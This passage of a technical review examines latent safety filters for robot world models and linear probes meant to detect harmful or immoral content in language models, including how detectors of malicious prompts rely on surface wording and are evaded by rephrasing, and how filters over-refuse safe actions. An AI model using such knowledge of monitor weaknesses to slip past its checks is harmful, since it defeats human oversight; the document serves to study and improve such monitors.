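| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
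| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Adding labels to the world model's training changed little, but the separate encoder roughly halved the refusals of safe actions. The planner then reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of episodes ending in a collision with the block fell from 11% to 1%.

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, consistent with their calibration guarantee. But the filter on the world model's code accepted 15% of the hazards the block caused. Most hazards in this maze involve walls, which never move, so the ball's position and velocity are enough to predict them. A filter can therefore meet its guarantee on average while performing much worse on an uncommon type of hazard.

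The theorem suggests a reason why action reconstruction did not preserve the block, though Mootz and colleagues do not investigate this. Its guarantee covers only what the actions can change, and no push moves the block. As long as the ball rolls freely, its position and velocity at the start and end of a window are enough to work out the pushes, wherever the block is. Knowing the block's position helps only when the ball hits it or is about to, which is rare in the training data.

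Next-state prediction adds little reason to encode the block. The block stays still within an episode, so a model that encodes its position can predict it perfectly, but leaving it out causes no error either unless there is a collision. SIGReg, which this world model did not use, might have helped by accident. It requires the encoder to spread out its codes, and the encoder could do this partly by encoding the static block, which is an easily predictable source of variety.

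The experiment does not show that the training loss alone caused the difference between the encoders. The world models used a transformer that produced 192 numbers, while the safety encoder used a convolutional network that produced 20, four of which were the ball's position and velocity. The safety encoder also learned to predict braking time. Training the convolutional network on the world model's loss, and the transformer on labels alone, would separate the effect of architecture from that of the loss. The researchers also used only one environment and trained each world model once.

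Refusal rates also depend on how easily a classifier can use the information it receives. The same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions when given the exact positions of the ball and the block, compared with 16% when given the safety encoder's code. The exact state contains everything relevant, but the safety encoder had already done part of the computation needed to classify actions as safe or unsafe.

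### Hazards that the camera does not show

A second encoder can't help if the images do not show the hazard. Kim and colleagues studied this problem with a real robot arm and two cooking tasks.

They distinguish two ways in which observations can fall short. An *estimation gap* exists when the robot can't tell from the observation whether it is violating a safety constraint now. For example, wax in a pan may be too hot without looking any different to a colour camera. A *prediction gap* exists when a failure is obvious once it happens but the robot can't foresee it. For example, a camera clearly shows rice spilling from a tilted opaque bottle, but it doesn't show beforehand whether the bottle is full or empty.

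For the wax task, the researchers built a filter with a method from Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. A classifier ℓ(z) is negative when the code z indicates a failure. The filter then learns a value V that looks ahead:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

Here z′ is the code that the world model predicts after action a. The minimum accounts for any failure along the way, and the maximum assumes that the robot always takes the safest available action. A negative V therefore means that the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. When V gets too low, the filter takes over and performs the action with the highest value.

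The filter was supposed to lift the pan off its hotplate before the wax overheated. It did so in all 20 trials with colour and infrared images, but failed in 85% of trials with colour images alone.

The colour-only filter often took over early enough, but then left the pan on the hotplate. In a test of its predictions, the colour-only world model could predict what lifting the pan would look like, but it wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat anyway. This is probably why the filter left the pan there, since V does not favour lifting over waiting if both seem to end in failure.

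In a simulated version, a vehicle heats up while it is inside a hot region, but in colour images it looks burnt only after it leaves. The filter trained on colour images stopped the vehicle inside the region, where it kept heating up but never looked burnt. The filter that also received infrared images drove it out in time.

Ordinary accuracy can hide such a gap. A linear probe on the encoded colour images of the wax was 87% accurate but accounted for only 22.1% of the uncertainty about the failure label. Failures were uncommon. Only about 10% of cases in the test of the world model's predictions were unsafe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would have been right about 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases, was 63% for the colour images, compared with 50% for guessing.

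In the rice task, the colour images accounted for 0.962 of the uncertainty about whether rice had spilled, so there was almost no estimation gap. But in 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model still put the probability of a spill below 20% for over half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

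Safety labels did not close the estimation gap. Kim and colleagues had already trained the wax world models with the label loss, so the encoder could learn any features that helped it recognise overheating. The colour-only filter still failed, as expected if the colour images lack the necessary information.

Training with an extra sensor was more effective. The researchers trained another world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. With this model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera at run time.

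This improved the model's ability to predict the outcome of an action from its own rollouts, but it did not add information to the colour images. The encoder's score was 0.15, no better than before. The F1 score for the predicted outcomes, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model with both cameras as input. The model had probably learned that lifting a pan cools it, whatever its exact temperature. The researchers could not determine whether the codes or the predicted dynamics were responsible for the improvement.

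However, the filter that had infrared only during training was overly cautious. Kim and colleagues measured how brightly the wax glowed in infrared when each filter took over, on a scale where 0.75 counts as failure. The filter with both cameras as input took over at 0.70 on average (standard deviation 0.07), while the filter that had infrared only during training took over at 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21). The latter had learned what to do but not when, so it often lifted the pan well before it had to.

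For the rice, the researchers did not change the world model. They calibrated the filter's threshold on 50 spills, aiming to accept at most about 12% of them. After calibration, the colour-only filter refused any action with a predicted spill probability above 2%, and the filter with touch refused those above 24%. Both allowed 14% of the pours with a full bottle, which is close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of the pours and the colour-only filter 18%. Calibration therefore made the colour-only filter safe by making it refuse most pours, including harmless ones.

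### Why other filters worked

Latent safety filters have worked well in other experiments. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model to reconstruct camera images of a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The filter classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a filter that received the car's true position and heading. The image-based filter prevented a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states where one was avoidable, and the other filter did so from 246.

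The obstacle was always in the centre, however, so the car's position and heading were enough to determine the danger. A code that omitted the obstacle would have worked just as well. In the maze, the block moved between episodes, so the filter could not learn a fixed position for it. The car experiment therefore does not show that reconstruction preserves obstacles. The researchers also trained the failure classifier together with the world model, which further pushed the encoder to keep whatever predicts a crash.

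In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Nakamura and colleagues again trained a reconstructive world model together with a failure classifier. The filter reduced the share of runs in which a block fell from 36% to 20%. In one example, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier alone detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. The code must therefore have captured some of the blocks' state, although the filter still failed to prevent more than half of the accidents.

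For a real robot arm handling an open bag of sweets, the researchers used DINOv2, an image encoder that others had trained on a large photo collection. They froze the encoder, trained the part that predicts the next code, and then trained a failure classifier on hand-labelled images. When the robot followed a policy that tended to lift the bag by the wrong end, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%. In most of the remaining spills, less than 5% of the sweets fell out.

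A frozen encoder removes one of the risks of latent prediction. Training can't lower the prediction error by dropping information from the codes, because the codes no longer change. But the encoder must still have kept the relevant information during its original training, in a form that suits the new task.

In Toso and colleagues' CartPole experiments, none of the models built on a frozen DINOv2 encoder supported the simple feedback rule, with or without action reconstruction. Near the balanced position, a small movement of the pole changed DINOv2's codes 22 to 26 times as much as it changed the physical state. The encoder kept the difference but exaggerated it, which made the next code hard to predict. With iBOT, another pretrained encoder, the codes changed about as much as the state, and one of the models with action reconstruction succeeded in every trial.

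In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five pretrained image encoders in simulated tasks. They trained each filter once with a frozen encoder and once with an encoder that could adapt to the safety task. Adaptation usually reduced the average number of unsafe states per episode. With a compact version of DINOv2's output, that average fell from 4.96 to 0.60 in a car task and from 1.28 to 0.42 in a humanoid robot task.

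In a third task, driving to a goal among hazards, the same change again increased both safety and caution. It reduced violations from 48.6 to 30.7 and the success rate from 44% to 26%. Without any filter, the car reached its goal every time but committed 61 violations.

Adapting the encoder also makes the world model's predictor useless until someone retrains it, because the predictor learned to work with the old codes. A separate safety encoder, as in the maze, avoids this problem.

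Tabbara and colleagues also found that an encoder that supports a good failure classifier may not support a good filter. The uncompressed output of DINOv2 gave some of the best classifiers after adaptation, but the filters built on it never had the fewest violations. Recognising a collision from an image is easier than recognising that one has become unavoidable, because whether a collision can be avoided also depends on speed and on what the robot can still do. A high probe score for visible failures is therefore weak evidence that a code will support a good filter.

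Training data matters too, even with a good encoder. The sweets experiment included 150 demonstrations in which the robot spilled some, so the world model could learn what leads to a spill. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model without such data, using images of a car that never entered a certain dangerous region. The model predicted that a car driving into the region would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on such predictions would accept the action.

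To prevent this, Seo and colleagues train several predictors with different starting weights on the same data. Their predictions tend to match in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones. The filter treats large differences as another kind of failure and steers the robot away from them. Conformal calibration again sets the threshold, but it uses familiar data because nobody has examples of the unknown hazards. It therefore limits the rate of false alarms in familiar situations, but not the rate of missed hazards.

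This method also depends on the encoder. If the encoder gives a new obstacle the same code as an empty floor, all the predictors receive a familiar input and predict that the way is clear.

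## Evidence from probes that language models encode harm and moral distinctions

People often write about harm, blame and unfairness, while data from robots that avoid accidents contains few examples of harm. A language model trained to predict text should therefore be more likely to encode such distinctions than a world model trained to predict a robot's next state. Researchers have often found moral distinctions in language models, but many of their studies used chat models, which are later trained on human judgements about acceptable answers. Isolating the effect of prediction requires base models, which have not had this later training.

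### A wellbeing direction found without labels

ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral scenarios, includes about 23,000 pairs of situations that crowdworkers ranked by how pleasant they would be for a typical person from the US. In one pair, someone buys a new toothbrush, and its bristles feel soft in one version and hurt the person's gums in the other.

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, looked for this ranking in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They standardised the vectors and used PCA to find the direction p in which the vectors varied most. To compare scenarios S and T, with vectors h(S) and h(T), their classifier received a single number:

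φ(S, T) = p · h(S) − p · h(T)

The labels determined only which end of the direction counted as pleasant and where to put the threshold. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, this classifier ranked 73.9% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large scored 74.6% after fine-tuning on all the labelled training pairs.

A direction found without labels is stronger evidence than a trained probe with the same score. A probe on these vectors would fit 1,536 weights to the labels, so it could combine many weak cues that have little to do with wellbeing. PCA does not use the labels, so if its direction ranks scenarios by pleasantness, then pleasantness, or something closely correlated with it, must be one of the main ways the vectors differ.

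Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios is still a form of supervision. Crowdworkers wrote the scenarios to differ in pleasantness, so pleasantness probably accounts for much more of the variation among them than it does in ordinary text.

The score of 73.9% is also one of the best from 14 models, five prompts and two ways of applying PCA. Average accuracy with one component was only about 53% to 63%, depending on the model family and the method. With 300 components, the averages rose to between 73% and 80%, but a classifier with 300 fitted weights is much closer to an ordinary probe. An earlier post, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), reported 73.7% when PCA was applied to the differences between paired scenarios, and at most 68.4% when it was applied to single scenarios. The paper's 73.9% comes from single scenarios,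 so the two accounts differ on which method produced the best result.

An embedding model is an imperfect test of next-token training. For OpenAI's embeddings, the paper cites a method based on contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. This could bring out a text's overall tone, whereas next-token training puts less pressure on a model to collect that tone in one vector. DeBERTa, which learned by predicting which words in a text had been replaced, is the family closest to purely predictive training, and it did little better than guessing when only a few components were used. The result suggests that a model can acquire a wellbeing direction without training on this task, but it is weak evidence that next-token prediction produces one.

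### Moral foundations before and after instruction tuning

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version shows more directly what pretraining contributes. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi et al., 2026) makes this comparison for seven open models: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B parameters), Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen3 (30B) and Mistral (7B). It uses Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

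The researchers began with more than 200 one-sentence vignettes for each moral foundation, and a similar number about social conventions as a non-moral control. A language model wrote most of them in the style of an established set, and human experts checked them. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the mean last-token activation for the convention vignettes from the mean for each foundation to get a direction v. They then projected human-labelled Reddit posts onto v. The posts were not used to compute v, so this tested whether the direction generalized from the vignettes to informal text. They measured separation, D, as the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, divided by the spread within the groups. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

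All seven base models showed some separation on each of the five foundations, with D between 0.16 and 0.71. Qwen2.5-7B showed the most, with an average D of 0.59 and an AUROC of 0.66. The median AUROC across the seven models was highest for authority (0.61) and lowest for loyalty (0.56).

These scores are better than chance but much too low for an alarm. If the posts' scores follow bell curves, a threshold that catches 80% of the moral posts at D = 0.59 also flags about 60% of the non-moral posts. The figures are also somewhat inflated because Yu and colleagues report results from the layer that best separated these same posts. In the base version of Llama-8B, the direction gave moral posts lower scores than non-moral ones at 33% of layers on average.

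There is good evidence, however, that instruction tuning did not create the structure. Tuning increased D by 0.35 for care in Llama-8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral, but reduced D for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. In the Llama models, it mainly made the directions more consistent. The share of layers where they pointed the wrong way fell from 33% to 4% in the smaller model and from 25% to 3% in the larger one.

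The directions agree with human labels to some extent, but their arrangement does not match Moral Foundations Theory, which groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity stood apart from the rest. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in every model, with a D between 0.06 and 0.27, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.52 to 0.58. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models separate morality into several irreducible dimensions. Their results support this for care and sanctity, but much less for fairness, loyalty and authority.

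The directions may also respond to a moral topic whether or not the text describes a violation, since care covers kindness as well as cruelty. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for latents aligned with each direction. In the base version of Llama-8B, one care latent responded to text about early childhood development. A post about a kind nurse could therefore score as high as one about an abusive nurse, which would make the direction a poor detector of harm.

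To test whether the models use these directions, Yu and colleagues steered with v at the last token while the models rated the items of a moral questionnaire from 1 to 5. The added vector was at most 20% as long as a typical activation vector at that layer. For each combination of model and foundation, they searched every layer for the steepest response in which the rating for the matching foundation changed almost in proportion to the steering strength. They found such a response in 68 of the 70 combinations, including all 35 with base models. Searching every layer makes such a response easier to find, which weakens this evidence.

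The size of the effect varied greatly between models. The reported slopes imply that the strongest push raised the average rating by about 0.08 points in the base version of Llama-8B and 0.28 in the tuned version. For Mistral, the increases were about 0.03 and 0.52. In the Qwen family, base models instead responded two to four times as strongly as tuned ones. Yu and colleagues also steered four models, two of them base models, with the ten sparse-autoencoder latents that best matched each foundation. Steering with these latents had a larger effect than steering with the original direction in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and foundation.

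A general tendency to choose high numbers is unlikely to fully explain the higher ratings for the matching foundation. The researchers corrected for such tendencies when scoring a second questionnaire, about personal values, and steering still shifted the answers as psychological theory predicts. Steering towards loyalty, authority and sanctity also made the models describe their politics as more conservative, which matches a pattern in human surveys. In the 11 models that took a general knowledge test, steering with v at these strengths lowered scores by at most 2.25 percentage points, so the shifts did not come simply from damage to the models' general abilities.

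### One moral scale or several?

A model might place all moral judgements on a single scale from good to bad, or it might keep different kinds of judgement apart. To investigate this, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on the five parts of ETHICS, each of which has its own kind of prompt:

| Framework | What the prompt asks |
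|---|---|
| Deontology | Should this scenario, which comes with an excuse, occur? |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is preferable? |
| Virtue ethics | Does this behaviour reflect this trait? |
| Justice | Is this scenario just? |
| Commonsense morality | Is this morally acceptable? |

The researchers tested six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, but only the smallest, Gemma-3-4B, was a base model. Probes on this model were 80% to 90% accurate, with the lowest accuracy for utilitarianism. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy ranged from 84% for utilitarianism to 95% for virtue ethics. The base model's results suggest that probes can score high on this benchmark without tuning.

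Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other frameworks. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on deontology was 67% accurate on virtue ethics, while one trained on commonsense morality was 51% accurate on justice, about the same as guessing. Transfer was also uneven in Gemma, where the probe trained on commonsense morality did badly on virtue ethics. They conclude that the models do not reduce ethics to one scale of good and bad.

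The conclusion may be right, but some of these transfers would fail even with only one scale. In the virtue task, "honest" is the correct answer for someone who returns a lost wallet and "dishonest" for someone who keeps it, so a correct answer can describe a good act or a bad one. In the utilitarian task, the correct answer depends on which scenario comes first, and that order is random. The failure to transfer from commonsense morality to justice is better evidence of separate scales, since both tasks require a moral verdict.

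Transferred probes also tended to stay confident when wrong. Their confidence could differ from their accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on average. A monitor trained on one kind of wrongdoing might therefore miss another kind while still reporting high confidence.

Xu and colleagues also tested three tuned models, selecting scenarios where the deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed. The models answered these less consistently over ten attempts, and probe disagreement correlated with inconsistency at 0.29 to 0.36. The researchers warn that difficult scenarios could cause both the probe disagreement and the inconsistent answers.

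The researchers also report two checks, made after submitting the paper, that weaken its main evidence. When they reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones, so the probes had relied partly on the benchmark's wording. Steering models along the probe directions changed their preference for option A or B but did not make their answers more accurate.

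Each prompt ended by asking for A or B, so the probes may have partly detected the letter the model was about to choose. This would explain the steering result and may be one reason it differs from the result of Yu and colleagues, who derived their directions from vignettes instead of multiple-choice answers. The uneven transfer could also come from probes that depend on wording, because each framework has its own template, though Xu and colleagues maintain that it still validly describes the models' structure.

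### Replacing labels with consistency

A probe trained on a benchmark's labels can learn the benchmark's quirks. Two other studies avoid this by searching for answers that are consistent with one another, and they use human labels only to score the result.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They added "Yes" and then "No" to each statement and recorded the activations for both versions. They trained a linear probe on these with Contrast-Consistent Search, an existing method that minimises

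loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the "Yes" and "No" versions. The squared sum is smallest when the two outputs add up to one, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The other term stops the probe from always outputting 0.5. The researchers then checked whether the final score, (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)/2, separated safe statements from harmful ones.

The study covered 16 base and tuned models. In the seven with at least two billion parameters, probe accuracy exceeded 62.5% at about 52% of layers and reached 75% at 28%. In the smaller models, it reached 62.5% at only 19% of layers and 75% at 1.6%. These figures combine base and tuned models, so they do not isolate the effect of predictive training. Tuned models tended to have higher accuracy and more consistent scores, so tuning probably accounts for part of the result.

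The study includes a useful control for negation. In one dataset of 625 pairs, the two statements in each pair differed only in whether they were negated. The word "not" appeared in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so a probe that detected only this word would be about 53% accurate. Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" and measured how far the probe contradicted itself:

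contradiction = p⁺(safe) · p⁺(harmful) + p⁻(safe) · p⁻(harmful)

The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. In the larger models, it differed by 0.32 on average between the datasets with "not" and the one with "ttt", but by only 0.07 between negated pairs and pairs that included freely reworded statements. The probes evidently responded to the meaning of "not", and not just to an extra word.

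But the method looks for agreement and disagreement, and many of the harmful statements are also false. The probes may therefore have found a direction for truth, like the one Ravfogel and colleagues studied. Such a direction would be less useful for detecting statements that are true but dangerous, such as working instructions for a poison.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the idea of consistency to a model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Their four models were all base models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral with 7 billion and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, marks claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as true or false. For claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it searches for labels that give a high value of

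Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled claims)

and do not contradict each other. The search starts with a few random labels. It then proposes labels one at a time and keeps any that raise the score. Sometimes it also keeps one that lowers the score, so that it does not get stuck with a poor set.

On 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements, the coherent labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, the base version of Llama-8B did only slightly better than guessing, and Llama-70B was right about 75% of the time. The coherent labels were also more accurate than the answers of the tuned chat versions. Fine-tuning on the coherent labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, and sometimes slightly better.

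The results on ETHICS varied more. Compared with asking directly, the search raised accuracy on commonsense morality from 65% to 86% for Llama-8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. On utilitarian comparisons, it raised accuracy only from 52% to 60% for Llama-8B and from 49% to 60% for Mistral. A single direction in OpenAI's embeddings scored 73.9% on the same task, so a model's output probabilities may be a poor measure of what its activations contain.

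This is the strongest evidence among the unsupervised results for the effect of pretraining, because every model was a base model and no human labels guided the search. But both benchmarks were public before these models were released, so the models may have seen some of the answers. Part of the commonsense set comes from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, and the training data could include those verdicts.

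Coherence can also reward uniform answers. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the search reduced errors on statements about human rights from 12% to 4%. The test measures how consistently a model affirms that various groups have each right, so a model that marked every statement as true would make no errors.

Although the method doesn't use a probe, it provides some evidence of linear readability. How much more probable a language model makes "true" than "false" depends on a weighted sum of its last-layer activations. This sum recovers the moral label fairly well when the prompt contains many other labelled claims, but often does much worse without them. The labelled claims apparently make the model represent the moral distinction in a direction where it would otherwise be harder to read.

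### How readable the distinctions are in base models

Moral distinctions are almost certainly present in a base model's activations, as almost any difference between prompts is. The probing studies show that simple methods can read out at least some of these distinctions, even without instruction tuning. Li and colleagues' toxicity probes on small base models support the same conclusion.

How well such methods work is much less certain. Linear probes on Gemma-3-4B were 80% to 90% accurate on ETHICS, but most AUROCs for the seven base models on Reddit posts were between 0.56 and 0.66. The models, labels and measures differ, so no single factor explains the gap. The Reddit figures probably understate how much information is linearly readable, because the researchers did not fit their directions to Reddit posts. Some of the accuracy on ETHICS probably comes from features other than moral content,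 because the researchers trained and tested the probes on the same templates, and the probes were sensitive to rewording.

The studies cover everyday cruelty, unfairness, prejudice and bad manners, which people discuss often. None of them tests rare technical hazards, on which a linear probe might do much worse.

A better test of whether next-token prediction produces moral distinctions would follow one base model through pretraining. At each checkpoint, researchers could train a probe on ETHICS and test it on reworded scenarios and on Reddit posts that describe either a violation or its acceptable counterpart. The untrained network would serve as a baseline, since even random weights can preserve differences in wording. If the probe's score on the new texts rose well above that baseline as the next-token loss fell, prediction would be the likely cause.

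## Why a probe can succeed or fail for the wrong reason

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If the harmful and harmless examples also differ in vocabulary, format or source, the probe can score high without detecting harm. A low score can also mislead, because the probe may have missed a distinction that the model represents.

### One word can be enough

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on ten-word prompts. Every harmful prompt contains the word "secretly", as in "How do I secretly read the emails of my neighbour?", and no harmless prompt does. A probe that detects only this word has an AUROC of 1.

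A probe can distinguish prompts that contain "secretly" from prompts that don't even if the model has learned nothing. In an untrained network, each word has its own random vector. Suppose these vectors have length 1 and 4,096 dimensions, and the probe receives the average of the vectors in a ten-word prompt. Two random vectors of this size are almost perpendicular, with a dot product of around 1/√4096, or 0.016. The dot product of the average with the vector for "secretly" is therefore about 0.1 if the prompt contains the word and about 0 if it doesn't, with random variation of about 0.005. The gap between the classes is about twenty times that variation.

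Rewriting the test prompts exposes the problem:

| Change to the test prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Half of the harmful prompts say "without being noticed" instead of "secretly". | 0.75 |
| All of the harmful prompts do. | 0.5 |
| All of the harmful prompts do, and every harmless prompt now contains "secretly", as in planning a surprise party. | 0 |

In the second row, half of the harmful prompts still score above every harmless one, and the other half tie with the harmless ones. An AUROC of 0.75 may therefore come from a crude cue that detects only half of the harmful prompts, and does not necessarily show that the model partly understands harm.

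### What detectors of malicious prompts had learned

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found similar problems in realistic detectors. They trained simple classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven chat models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to separate malicious from benign prompts. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

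The researchers then tested the classifiers on datasets not used in training. They report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, but their detailed results differ sharply by type of prompt. The classifiers labeled most unfamiliar prompts benign, so accuracy fell by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a set of benign instructions. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful prompts, it fell by 56 to 99 points, in one case to zero.

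Each of these test sets contains only one class, so accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. A classifier could score every AdvBench prompt above every Dolly prompt and still call them all benign. Its AUROC for the two sets would be 1, but its accuracy on AdvBench would be zero. The results show that the detectors would fail in use, but not how far their ability to rank prompts had declined. (In the wax task, accuracy misled in the other direction, because failures were rare.)

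Further experiments traced the problem to surface cues. Naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, were 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, and usually above 95%. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three of the models still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the prompts as harmless. The probes also misclassified as malicious 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

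The false alarms about bread are the most convincing of these results, because only the instruction pattern was left to trigger them. The recovery after rephrasing is weaker evidence, because all the rephrased prompts were benign and probes of this kind had already classified most unfamiliar text as benign.

Probes failed in much the same way when they were trained on other layers or used a small neural network instead of a linear classifier. They also failed on base models. A probe on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B recognised 47% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 42% for the chat version. But all these probes had the same kind of training data, in which no harmless prompt followed the malicious pattern, so relying on that pattern caused no errors in training. The same activations may have contained a better direction that this training did not select for.

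When Wang and colleagues asked three of the chat models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on Alpaca (another set of ordinary instructions), Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes do not use this understanding. That is plausible, but they asked about the original prompts. Asking about bombs and bread would have better tested whether the models also relied on phrasing.

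### Following a probe through training

Qian and colleagues (2024) probed 360 checkpoints from one model's pretraining, but tracked only accuracy. A preprint by Reblitz-Richardson (2026), *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, adds better controls. It covers 37 early checkpoints of the base model OLMo-2 1B, from random weights to about 76 billion tokens of training.

The simplest test used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Probes on the untrained network were less than 60% accurate. By step 4,000, average accuracy across layers had reached about 95%, and it hardly changed after that. The model had evidently learned something relevant, but perhaps only which words have moral overtones.

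For a harder test, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs in which the action stays the same and a milder word changes its moral status. In one pair, someone lies to her parents either to "protect" or to "humiliate" her younger brother. Accuracy did not pass 60% until around step 5,000. The four kinds of pairs varied the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. A probe trained on three kinds also worked on the fourth, although the fourth shared almost none of their contrasting words.

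This result rules out memorisation of words, but the probe could still be detecting tone. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all negative words, and a trained model represents words with similar meanings in similar ways. The preprint's baseline treats all words as unrelated, so it can't detect this similarity. Averaged word vectors from a trained model would be a stricter baseline. But tone alone would not explain success on every pair. For example, giving bread to a "hungry" stranger is kinder than giving it to a "wealthy" one, although "wealthy" is the more pleasant word.

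Another study examined harmful requests more directly, but it deserves less weight because it is an exploratory, unreviewed forum report that the forum's automatic filter rejected. It followed Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints, from random weights to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint, the researchers computed the mean activation for Alpaca prompts and for each of seven kinds of harmful prompt, such as violence or privacy violations, and took the direction from the Alpaca mean to each harmful mean. Even near initialisation, these directions separated harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9. Differences in vocabulary were apparently enough to separate them, as in the toy example.

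After a language model reworded the test prompts, the AUROC at early checkpoints was about 0.6 to 0.8 and rose unevenly with further training. The researchers also compared harmful prompts with the harmless versions that Wang and colleagues made from them. Both classes then had the same phrasing, and the untrained model scored about 0.5 to 0.7. Scores rose more steadily with training, as expected if the model gradually learns to represent the difference in content. When only the harmless prompts were reworded, some early checkpoints scored high again, probably because rewording one class can create a difference in style that the probe uses as a new shortcut.

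The researchers also used the directions to steer the finished chat model. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its output incoherent or had no reliable effect. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards modestly changed how often it refused requests, and those from after instruction tuning had a much stronger effect. Probe scores and steering results conflict here too, but training rearranges a model's activations, so an early direction may fail only because it no longer fits the final model.

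### What each control rules out

Without controls, a high probe score supports only a modest conclusion. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports probes trained on 300 AdvBench and 300 Alpaca prompts and concludes only that the model keeps these two sets distinguishable. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) concludes from F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks that Llama-3.1-8B stores safety information in linearly separable form. But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on the model's 4,096 last-layer activations needs only 4,097. The scores therefore do not by themselves show that the information is linearly separable.

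Several controls can support a stronger conclusion:

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What can still produce a high score |
|---|---|---|
| The same probe on an untrained network | The score comes from word identity and the network's architecture alone. | Word associations learned in training |
| Random labels | The probe scores well on any labels, for example because test prompts also appear in training. | Any consistent difference between the classes, including their source |
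| A classifier that sees only the text | Counts of words or phrases are enough. | Cues that word counts miss, such as similar meanings |
| Description length | The probe needs many examples to learn the distinction. | A simple cue, such as "secretly" |
| Matched pairs | The score comes from features that the pairs hold constant. | Features that still differ within pairs |
| Transfer to new sources | The cue is peculiar to the training datasets. | A cue that all the datasets share |

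Random labels matter because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples. With d activations, a linear probe can fit any labels for up to d + 1 examples, unless the examples are arranged in an unusual way. Perfect accuracy on 1,000 training prompts is therefore not evidence that a model with 4,096 activations encodes the distinction. On held-out prompts, a probe trained on random labels should score 0.5 on average. In the Olmo 3 study, the average over 20 such trials was 0.51, but individual trials at later checkpoints varied widely, so a single trial with random labels is not enough.

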